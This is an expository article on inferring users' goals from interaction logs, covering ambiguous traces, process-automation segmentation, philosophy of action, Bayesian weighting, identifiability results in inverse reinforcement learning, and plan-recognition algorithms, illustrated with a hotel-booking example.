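# Inferring a user's goals from interaction logs when one behaviour fits several goals

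## What interaction logs record, and why one trace can fit several goals

An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what a person did in a piece of software, such as what they clicked and typed, how far they scrolled, where they paused and which screens they viewed. Goal inference is the attempt to work out from this record what the person was trying to achieve. It is useful to search engines, shopping sites and makers of office software, as well as to proactive assistants, which offer help or act without waiting for a request. Data is plentiful, and *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) puts the volume of such logs at terabytes an hour.

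The same record often fits several goals. Someone who sorts a list of hotels by price and clicks on the first one may want the cheapest hotel in town. They may also be happy with any decent hotel and have clicked on that one because it was at the top. Or they may have stayed there last year, remember that it was the cheapest, and be looking for it again. In all three cases, the trace, which is the part of the log used to infer the goal, consists of the same two entries.

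### From a click to a reason

A hotel booking has at least four layers. The lowest is the event, in which the user presses the mouse button 412 pixels from the left edge of the window and 88 from the top. That event amounts to an action, choosing "sort by price". The action is part of a task, booking a hotel, and the task has a reason, such as a job interview in that town on Tuesday morning. Recording software captures the event and usually the action, but a person or program has to infer the task and the reason.

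In *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, Abb and Rehse (2022) reviewed twelve research approaches to recording such logs and nine commercial tools. Six attributes recurred: the type of action, the element the user acted on, that element's place in the program's layout, the application, any text entered, and the time. All twelve research approaches store the time, but only about half store the text. None of the six attributes is the user's goal, and most of the research logs initially have no identifier showing which events belong together. In the commercial tools, a person adds the task label by hand.

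Even the step from event to action takes context. Abb and Rehse print a twenty-row sample log of someone creating a new keyword in a business application. Two of the rows read "click confirm". One saves the keyword and the other confirms that the user wants to log out, and only the column for the surrounding panel distinguishes them. *HATS* (2026), a method for producing training data for programs that operate software, gives a similar example of a "+" button that creates a folder on one screen and adds a contact on another. Different events can also represent the same action, as when a user undoes a mistake with a keystroke, a menu item or an arrow icon. Researchers call this kind of mapping between events and actions many-to-many.

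Much of the detailed evidence on the next layer up, from actions to tasks, comes from robotic process automation, which builds software robots that repeat clerical routines through the same screens a clerk would use. To build a robot from a log, an engineer has to know which clicks belong to which routine. *Exploring the Challenge of Automated Segmentation in Robotic Process Automation* (Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella, 2021) describes an employee at a university department in Rome who handles travel requests. In one routine she copies a request from a spreadsheet into a web form. In another she approves or rejects insurance for travellers who want to take their own car. Both start with logging in to the mail account and opening a message. The next click shows why she opened the message, since a download belongs to the first routine and a link to the second. But she logs in once and then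 does both routines, so the login serves both and no later click can assign it to just one.

Agostinelli and colleagues (2021) assessed twelve methods from their published descriptions and found none that could, in general, handle actions shared by several routines. They judged that only one could handle even the simplest such case, and it fails when the clerk switches back and forth between routines. In *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation*, de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli (2025) present a method that tolerates slips and corrections better than earlier ones. It cuts the log after every action known to end a routine, counts how often each action occurs in each piece, and groups pieces with similar counts. But each piece is a consecutive stretch of the log, so a clerk who alternates between two routines will still produce pieces that contain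 actions from both.

A toy example from a hospital shows how quickly the possible interpretations of a trace multiply. It uses a process log rather than a log of screen use, but the structure is the same. In *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues (2025) take six events: staff contact a patient, gather clinical data, draw blood, measure blood pressure, measure temperature and insert a cannula. Preparation, hospitalization and pre-surgery are the three activities that could have produced them. The first event fits only preparation, the second fits two activities, the next three fit all three, and the last fits only pre-surgery. That gives 54 ways to label the trace. If every patient is known to go through all three activities, once each and in that order, ten remain. This background knowledge rules out most of the labellings but does not settle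 whether the temperature measurement belongs to hospitalization or pre-surgery. The method that Fazzinga and colleagues propose therefore returns a ranked list of the interpretations that remain possible.

Language models have made labelling much easier. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* gives them log entries containing little more than a date, a time and a name such as ClickedLayoutRibbon, and reports that they reliably describe the higher-level activity across several domains. These descriptions identify the task but not the reason for it. The instructions given to such systems also tend to rule out overlapping or interleaved goals. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) requires every step to belong to exactly one goal and every group of steps to be continuous. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), which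 infers a person's life goals from screen activity, also asks for continuous segments. These rules keep the output tidy but misrepresent the clerk's login in Rome.

### Kinds of ambiguity

The goals that fit a trace often differ only in how specific they are. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) had people and language models describe the goal behind recorded sessions on websites and phones, and they name this as a frequent source of ambiguity. In their example, a user who books a sushi restaurant may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi restaurant, or somewhere to eat in the area. They say one task "satisfies" another if every reasonable way of completing the first also completes the second, so booking that restaurant satisfies booking somewhere to eat, but not the reverse. The difference shows only when something goes wrong. If the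 restaurant is full, an assistant will book the place next door only if it inferred the broad goal.

Other candidate goals do not nest, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. A traveller might take an aisle seat for the legroom or to get off the plane quickly. In one of the sessions that Berkovitch and colleagues examined, the user picked a truck that was both the cheapest on the page and the only one with 12-inch wheels. Both people who described the session wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck, but the task was to book one with 12-inch wheels. Their guess was reasonable, since nothing the user did earlier had pointed to wheels and wanting a low price is far more common.

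A reader can tell that the truck was ambiguous only by knowing which other trucks were on the page, and many logs don't record that. The sample log from Abb and Rehse has a column that lists the options in a drop-down menu at the moment the user chose from it. Without that column, the entry would show only the option the user chose.

The same action can also express different states of mind. Someone who scrolls through a contract in four seconds may know it by heart or may have given up on it. *GUIDE* (2026), a test of whether language models can follow what people are doing in programs such as Photoshop and Excel, treats hovering, undoing and repeatedly opening menus as signals of what the user intends. They probably do signal something, but a cursor that hovers over a button for six seconds could belong to someone who is lost or someone who is choosing with care, and those two users want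 different things from an assistant. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* has the labelling model mark each operation as likely habitual, likely deliberate or unclear, so the model at least doesn't have to guess when the evidence is ambiguous.

Some actions have no visible effect. If someone opens the alarm screen on a phone, sees an alarm already set for six, and closes the screen, they may have wanted to set the alarm or only to check it. Berkovitch and colleagues found the same ambiguity with an instruction to turn on WiFi that was already on. People who saw only the session thought the goal was to show the WiFi settings. Thinking leaves even less evidence. Hienert and Mutschke point out in *Challenges for Measuring Usefulness of Interactive IR Systems with Log-based Approaches* that when a user of a search system compares two results, or learns something from one, this happens in the user's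 head, where the system can't detect it. At best the log has a gap of forty seconds, which would look the same if the user had stepped away.

Finally, people do several things at once. A man looks up last year's rent in his bank account while he fills in a tax return and argues with his landlord in a chat window. The lookup may serve the tax return, the argument or both. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that each recorded session completes one task, but they expect real use to be messier, with interruptions and changing goals.

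### One act under several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe discusses a version of this problem in *Intention* (1957). She describes a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the water and that the people in the house are the leaders of a murderous government. He is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply, and poisoning the inhabitants. On Anscombe's account, these are four true descriptions of one action. He is also casting a shadow on some rocks, but he need not intend that. Anscombe distinguishes the descriptions by asking the man "why?", in the sense that asks for a reason. If he can reply that he wasn't aware he was doing that, the action was not intentional under that description.

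She then describes a second man who also knows about the poison but says he doesn't care about it. He says he wants his pay and is doing his usual job. Anscombe holds that he intentionally replenishes the water supply but does not intentionally poison anyone. The two men know the same facts, and a camera pointed at the pump could record the same film of both.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson describes how he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. These are four descriptions of one act. His wish for light explains why he turned on the light, but it does not explain his alerting the prowler in the same way. Davidson adds that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason they did it. Whoever booked the truck may well have been glad of the low price without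 having booked it for that reason.

"Ambiguity" therefore covers two different cases. In the first, several descriptions of what the user is doing are true at once, so there is no need to choose between them. The hotel user, for example, is clicking a link, looking at a hotel and planning a trip. In the second, the candidates are competing alternatives, as with the wheels and the price. A study that marks "book a hotel" as wrong because its answer key lists "get to the interview" is treating a difference in description as an error about the user. People also shift between such descriptions of their own actions, which adds to the difficulty.

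### Weighing the candidate goals

Where the candidates are rivals, the standard way to weigh them is Bayes' rule. It needs two numbers for each candidate. The prior is how probable the goal was before the trace. The likelihood is how probable the trace is if the user has that goal. The result, the posterior, is how probable the goal is after the trace:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{trace}) = \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})}{\text{sum of the same product over all candidate goals}}$$

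For the user who sorts by price and clicks the first hotel, suppose the numbers are these:

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cheapest hotel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| any decent hotel | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| this particular hotel | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability of "any decent hotel" fell from 0.6 to 0.25 because people with that goal might do many other things, such as sort by rating, look at the map, or click on the fourth hotel because of its photograph. The trace therefore carried some information, but it didn't help distinguish "the cheapest hotel" from "this particular hotel". The odds of the first against the second stayed at 3 to 1 because the trace was equally probable under both goals, so both were multiplied by 0.9.

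Repeating the same observation can't separate two of these goals. If the user comes back and does exactly this again, with the same hotel at the top of the list, the posteriors become 0.70, 0.07 and 0.23, assuming that the goal stays the same and that each visit depends on nothing else. After a third visit they are 0.74, 0.02 and 0.25, and with more visits they approach 0.75, 0 and 0.25. A thousand visits would rule out "any decent hotel" for all practical purposes but leave the other two at 3 to 1, a ratio that comes entirely from the priors. Goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation observed are observationally equivalent, a relation that mathematicians have worked out in general form. A different situation would separate these two, for instance a week in which some other hotel is cheaper.

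These results depend on numbers that someone has to supply. The 0.9 for "this particular hotel" is generous, since most people who want a particular hotel would presumably type its name. With 0.3 instead, the posteriors are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The results depend just as much on which goals are listed. The user might own the hotel across the street and be checking a competitor's price. Leaving that goal out of the table amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so no trace can raise its posterior above zero. One user's log also can't show how often people with a given goal behave in a given way. Estimating that requires data from people whose goals are already known.

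### How a study settles what the goal was

Researchers who study goal inference always score inferred goals against a reference goal, which they treat as the true one. They can get a reference goal in five ways, and each limits what a study can show.

A researcher can be certain of a user's goal by simulating the user, for example with a program that clicks through a site to find the cheapest hotel. De Leoni and colleagues did the equivalent for office routines. They used nine artificial logs that came with exact models of the routines they contained, and imitated human error by deleting actions or inserting random ones at rates from 10 to 40 percent. The right answer is known in such a test, but the behaviour is only as realistic as the rules that generate it. People's mistakes are not random insertions, since someone who copies the wrong cell usually copies the one next to it.

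A researcher can also assign the goal to a real person, with an instruction such as "book the cheapest hotel in Lisbon for Friday". The sessions that Berkovitch and colleagues used were recorded this way, after the tasks had been written. The clicks are human, but the participant didn't choose the goal. How often each goal turns up depends on the people who wrote the tasks, so the priors in such a collection may not hold elsewhere. Participants also have no reason to hesitate over the photographs of a hotel they won't be staying in.

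Asking users gets closer to their real goals. *GUIDE* collected 67.5 hours of screen recordings from 120 demonstrations in which people thought aloud as they worked, although the researchers supplied the forty open-ended tasks. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* lets users reject or edit the goals that the system proposes. But asking is limited by what users can report, and Hienert and Mutschke observe that users often cannot explain or categorize what they are doing, or drift from one task into another. A user who planned to "find somewhere to stay" may never have decided between the cheapest hotel and a decent one.

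When logs are very large, researchers can't ask every user what they wanted, so they infer the goal from later behaviour. If a user clicks on a hotel and then books it, researchers count the click as a sign that the user wanted the hotel. This method works at any scale and with people using the system for their own purposes. But the booking is also logged behaviour, and it fits all three candidate goals just as the click did.

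An assistant can also test its guess by acting on it and seeing how the user responds. Suppose it offers a cheaper hotel two streets away and the user takes it. This is strong evidence that the user wasn't set on a particular hotel. It is much weaker evidence about whether they wanted the cheapest hotel or any decent one, because a user with either goal might accept. If the user declines, they may only have disliked the interruption.

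## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal

The odds between wanting the cheapest hotel and wanting that particular hotel stay the same however often the hotel user repeats the same two clicks. Researchers call the general form of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which represents the goal by giving each step a number, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and a model of the environment, and searches for a reward function that explains the behaviour.

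The model of the environment lists the states a person can be in (for a website, roughly the screens), the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. It also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. A policy describes behaviour by giving the probability of every action in every state. Most of the theorems below assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, so the ambiguity they describe doesn't come from a shortage of data.

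### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward R belongs to this set if, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

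R lists one reward per state. P_π holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a holds those under action a. The inverse matrix adds up the discounted rewards from each state onwards. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads to a future at least as good as the one after action a. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, satisfies it whatever the person did, because every action is optimal when all outcomes are equally good. Amin and Singh add that watching the person in more environments can't exclude a constant reward, because it fits any behaviour in any environment.

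An analyst can throw out constant rewards by hand, since few people visit a booking site with no preference about anything. That still leaves a family of rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had described a year earlier. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for each step from state s to state s′ as follows:

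$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy stays the same because the additions cancel. Entering a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts its potential, discounted by γ. If final states have potential zero, only the potential of the starting state remains, which the user's choices can't affect. Engineers use this technique, known as reward shaping, to give a learning program hints without changing what it should finally do. It is a problem for goal inference because even optimal behaviour can't show which of these rewards the user has.

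For example, a booking site might have three states: a list of hotels, a hotel's page, and "booked", where the session ends. From the list, the user can open the page or book at once. From the page, they can book or go back to the list. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Reward A gives 10 for booking from the page, where the user can choose a good room, 6 for booking from the list, and 0 for every other action. Reward B is reward A after shaping, with a potential of 8 for the page and 0 for the other two states.

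| Step | Reward A | Added by shaping | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the page | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 0 = 7.2 | 7.2 |
| book from the list | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| book from the page | 10 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |
| go back to the list | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −8 |

Under reward A, opening the page and then booking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 6 for booking at once. Under reward B, it is worth 7.2 + 0.9 × 2, which is also 9. Once the user is on the page, booking is worth 1.9 more than going back under both rewards. But reward A describes a user who wants a good room and puts up with the page to get it, while reward B describes one who enjoys reading about hotels and hardly cares about booking one.

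Occasional mistakes don't reveal the user's goal either. In a common model of noisy choice, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. At a moderate noise level (an exponent of 1 per unit of reward), a user opens the page about 95 percent of the time if opening it is worth 3 more than not opening it. The difference is 3 under both rewards, so mistakes are equally frequent under both.

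Noise does help an observer infer how much better one action is than another. Suppose booking from the list were worth 8 instead of 6. A perfect maximiser would still open the page every time, but the noisy user would now book from the list 27 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Perfect behaviour fits every reward that makes the same actions best, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour also reveals how much better those actions are, so it fits far fewer rewards. An observer can therefore learn more from a user who errs, provided the errors follow the assumed formula.

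### Narrowing the set

For noisy users there is an exact formula for what remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, weighted by a number λ. They show that every reward f behind a policy π has the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

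where T gives the transition probabilities and v(s) is the total value the person expects from state s onwards. Behaviour determines the first term. It places no restriction on v, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward. A count of unknowns explains why. With n states and k actions in each there are n × k rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free. On the booking site there are four rewards to find, and behaviour supplies two numbers, one for each screen where the user has a choice.

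*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite lists of states to continuous states. It proves that the rewards behind one behaviour still differ only by shaping and by changes to steps that have zero probability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that two such rewards produce data with the same distribution, so no statistical method can distinguish them using only the logged data.

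The usual solution is to add a condition that only one reward in the set satisfies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a condition that statisticians call a normalization. One example is to fix the reward of one action per state at zero. If an analyst of the booking site does this for the booking action on both screens, the only reward that fits, reward C, gives 3 for opening the page and −4.6 for going back. Reward C predicts the same clicks as A and B but gives booking a room no value.

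More data can't correct a bad choice of condition. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves bounds on the error after a finite number of observations, but the target is one reward chosen from the set by a least-squares rule. An estimate can converge on that target without getting closer to what the person wanted. Guesses about people are more promising than conventions, though they may not identify the goal either. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours, among other things, sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. That would count against reward B, but A and C each have two zeros among four steps, so sparsity doesn't show whether this user wants a room.

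### Watching the user in several environments

Observing an agent in a changed environment can give information about its goals that further observation in the original environment can't. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be attracted only to x, or also slightly to square y, which is on the way. After the experimenter moves some walls, the two explanations predict different routes. In one new maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also shows how the rewards at x and y compare.

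They distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which experiments can remove, from ambiguity about units. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead a perfect maximiser to the same choices in every environment, so they can be treated as the same goal. If the experimenter can arrange any transitions between states, the number of environments needed to find everything else grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The method first compares states in pairs, halving the list of candidates each time, until it has found the best and worst states. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a lottery between those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches.

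Amin and Singh consider such an all-powerful experimenter unrealistic. A travel site, for example, could not offer its visitors lotteries between its best and worst hotels. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best estimate they tried was off by more than 5 on the value of at least one square.

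Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because their agent's noisy choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. An observer who knows the agent's policy under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, can work out the reward up to an added constant, as long as a single reward explains both policies. The exact condition is that a certain system of linear equations has only trivial solutions. The system has one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds when actions have varied enough effects.

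The booking site shows how a second discount factor helps. One can read γ as the probability that the connection survives each click. Suppose the user boards a train where γ drops to 0.5. Under reward A, going through the hotel page is now worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the user books from the list for 6. Under reward B, going through the page is worth 7.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.2, so the user still opens it. The user's behaviour on the train would therefore distinguish A from B, but only if the user's wishes stayed the same and the observer knew how bad the connection was.

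A change in where actions lead can also help, depending on what determines the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the state the user ends up in, shaped rewards keep the same best policy under any transitions, and only a change of discount factor will distinguish them. The theorem also assumes that the policies are known exactly. When they are estimated and the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

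### Which ambiguities matter for which use

A system may not need to know the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues give a test for when ambiguity is harmless. They group rewards that would produce the same data, and separately group rewards that would lead to the same result in the intended use. If every group of the first kind lies inside a group of the second, the data are good enough for that use, because all rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. A, B and C are interchangeable for an assistant that only has to work out the best sequence of clicks on the current booking site.

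By this test, nearly every kind of data they study is enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. One exception is a set of error-free comparisons, in which a person says which of two courses of events is better but never by how much. When outcomes are uncertain, the order alone doesn't determine which gamble to take. Noisy comparisons between short fragments of behaviour determine every reward except those for steps that can't occur. This result requires the noise to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and the person to repeat each comparison infinitely many times.

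Goals that fit the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose that booking from the list gives the user a random room, at the front or the back of the hotel with equal probability, and that this is worth 6 on average. Front rooms might be worth 12 and back rooms nothing, or the other way round, or both might be worth 6. Behaviour on the present site is the same in all three cases. If the hotel fills up and nine out of ten random rooms are now at the back, booking from the list is worth 1.2, 10.8 or 6 respectively. In the second case, it is now better than going through the hotel's page, which is worth 9.

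Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transitions differ. For any pattern of average rewards, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and produces that pattern in the new environment at every state and action whose transitions changed. The result requires a reward that can vary with the state reached, as it does with the front and back rooms. If the reward can vary this way, the learning method's built-in biases, rather than the data, determine what the system will do at those states and actions.

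Later work therefore has a weaker goal than identifying the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof from 2022 that linearly independent transition matrices across the observed environments guarantee transfer to a new environment, even if the reward remains partly unknown. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with several agents who respond to one another, and its goal is a reward that approximately preserves how the other players respond. Finding even such a reward can be impossible when the observer has seen only one fixed pair of policies.

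### When the observer doesn't know how the user errs

These results all assume a rational user, or a user whose errors follow a known formula. Real users also err in systematic ways, such as planning only one step ahead, forgetting what they saw on the previous page, or letting an irrelevant number influence what they will pay. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals if these errors are unknown. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

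Given any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. They call the proof trivial: take the planner that ignores the reward and does what the person did. Among the pairs that explain a user who opens the hotel page and then books are these:

- reward A, with a planner that makes the total reward as large as possible
- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that opens the page and books regardless
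- a reward of 1 for whatever the user in fact does at each moment, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward
- the negative of reward A, with a planner that makes the total as small as possible

With the signs reversed, opening the page and booking is worth −9 and booking at once −6, so the anti-rational user, who always picks the worst option, opens the page. This user also does exactly what the rational user with reward A would do on every other website. Amin and Singh's remedy therefore fails here, because no new environment can separate two pairs that agree in all of them. Bayes' rule doesn't avoid the problem either, because the likelihood of a trace given a goal depends on how probable each planner is, and someone has to supply that prior before any behaviour can count as evidence.

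Preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do, does not remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. The planner that ignores the reward is little more than that program, so it is among the simplest explanations. So is the planner that collects a reward for each thing the user did. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one.

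The last step in the argument is that the pair people would recognise as correct is more complicated than these. This step is a conjecture, supported by several reasons. A correct account would have to specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and people change their minds about what is rational when someone argues with them. It is therefore plausible that a good account needs information the behaviour doesn't contain.

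The strength of the simplicity result depends partly on what "comparable" means. Two explanations count as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than some constant, which depends on the programming language. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. If reversing the signs added ten bits, a preference for simplicity would therefore favour the rational user. It would not count against the planner that ignores the reward, though, because the paper argues that this explanation is shorter than the correct one.

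The practical danger is that an assistant acts on the wrong pair. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest shortfall any policy could produce. Behaviour alone can't rule out that reward, because it rules out none.

Their poker example involves an ordinary planner. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds an unlikely pair of tens. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense under either one, given the matching belief. A log of the game would record the call but not her belief.

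### Assumptions about error, and when equivalence is harmless

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals from behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough. Researchers can write such assumptions down and test some of them.

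*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known and using these examples to learn how behaviour relates to reward. On a booking site, a researcher could pay people for finding the cheapest room, record their detours and mistakes, and then look for the same patterns in other users. This still assumes that the participants want the payment, but that is easier to accept than the assumption that users are perfectly rational. It is less safe to assume that people search the same way when they book their own holiday. Someone may search carelessly in a paid study but spend three evenings comparing hotels for a honeymoon.

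*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a method which assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption, while one which assumes the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. A somewhat better account of human error can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete, though it can't come from users' unexplained behaviour alone.

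When several goals predict the same behaviour, a system that only predicts can use any of them as long as nothing changes. A browser that preloads the page a user is about to open will preload the same page whether it assumes the user is rational or anti-rational. But an assistant meant to help the user has to use the right reward. If it used the negative of reward A, it would treat the user as someone who hates good rooms and keeps booking them by mistake, and it would try to prevent the next booking.

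Acting on an inferred goal also changes the situation. Suppose an assistant adds a button to the list for booking the well-chosen room directly, and booking this room is worth as much through the button as from the page. A user with reward A gets 10 from the button and 9 from the old route, so they will welcome the button. A user with reward B, who was indistinguishable from the first user before the button was added, gets 2 instead of 9 because the button skips the part they enjoyed.

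### Assumptions that real logs break

The theorems usually assume that the observer sees every relevant state, but many logs omit the options the user turned down. Users also have a partial view, since someone on the first page of hotel results doesn't know the prices on the second. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that when a decision-maker sees the full state, there are finitely many policies to compare, so the condition from Ng and Russell amounts to a finite list of inequalities. When the decision-maker sees only part of the state and acts on beliefs, there is a continuum of possible policies. The observer then has to allow for mistaken beliefs, since a user who skips the second page may want the cheapest hotel and think they have found it.

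Another assumption is that the observer knows the environment and the discount factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that none of the standard models of behaviour is robust to an error in either. For example, the user on the train has reward A and books from the list because the connection keeps failing. An analyst who assumes a γ of 0.9 will conclude that the route through the hotel page is worth less than 6, and so that booking from the page is worth less than about 6.7. This excludes the true value, which is 10. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that this can happen in general: with wrong discount factors, the rewards that reproduce the behaviour may not include the true one. In its experiments, observing many people who shared a reward but looked ahead to different distances left few combinations of discount factors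 possible, which helps if an analyst can find many people with the same goal.

The goal also has to stay fixed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists multiple reward functions, incomplete perception and incomplete models among the cases that need extensions of the standard method. Later work has made progress on goals with stages, such as comparing two hotels and then booking one. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) represents such a goal as a small machine that tracks which steps are complete and changes the rewards accordingly. The paper's algorithm recovers this machine, or an equivalent one, if the agent acts optimally and the observer knows how the agent acts after every history up to a certain finite length. The observer also needs an upper limit on the number of stages. A user who abandons the hotel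 search halfway and starts looking for a campsite has changed goals, and a machine with a fixed set of stages covers this only if the campsite was one of them.

Finally, a real log is short. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and their estimate becomes exact only if every state comes up infinitely often. Rare actions cause the most trouble because the reward in their formula contains the logarithm of the action's probability. With λ at 1, an action that a user takes once in a thousand visits and one taken once in ten thousand differ by 2.3 in reward. That is most of the lead of 3 that opening the page has over booking from the list, yet a log of five hundred visits may well contain neither action. The error bound for exact recovery in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* also grows as the least likely action becomes rarer.

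Pooling logs from many users gives larger counts, but it requires assuming that they all share one reward. If half of a site's visitors always open the hotel page and the other half always book from the list, the pooled log shows each action half the time. A method that assumes a single noisy user will infer that the user values the two actions equally, which may not be true of any visitor.

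## Goal-recognition algorithms tested in simulation and against human judgement

A reward function can describe almost any preference, which is one reason so many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Goal-recognition algorithms have an easier problem, because they only have to choose which goal on a given short list best explains a few observed actions. No algorithm can separate goals that predict the same actions, but a short list may contain few such goals. Researchers mostly test these algorithms on artificial agents, whose goals they set themselves.

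### Matching actions to a library of plans

Early methods use a plan library, which lists the steps that make up each activity. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) defined the task as finding the smallest set of top-level activities that accounts for all the observed actions.

Suppose a library contains three activities. A job interview involves booking a train, booking a hotel and printing a CV. A city break involves booking a train, booking a hotel and buying museum tickets. Visiting one's parents involves only booking a train. When a user books a train, any of the three activities could explain it. If the user also books a hotel, the visit to the parents no longer explains both bookings. If the user then prints a CV, only the interview explains all three actions. If the user goes on to buy museum tickets, no single activity explains all four, and the explanation with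 the fewest activities is an interview plus a city break. The user may just be filling an afternoon between the interview and the train home, but the library doesn't include that possibility.

Choosing the explanation with the fewest activities doesn't help when two explanations have the same number, and it can favour one unlikely activity over two common ones. If a customer orders a dark suit and a bouquet, the choice would be a funeral, because that one activity explains both orders. But suppose one customer in 500 is going to a funeral, one in 20 needs a suit for work, and one in 10 is sending birthday flowers. If the last two are independent, one customer in 200 is doing both, which makes that explanation 2.5 times as probable as the funeral (assuming that each activity always leads to its purchases).

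*A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) describes a system that chooses between plans by probability. The system uses a set of rules to turn stored facts about the world into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. It then evaluates the network to find the most probable plans.

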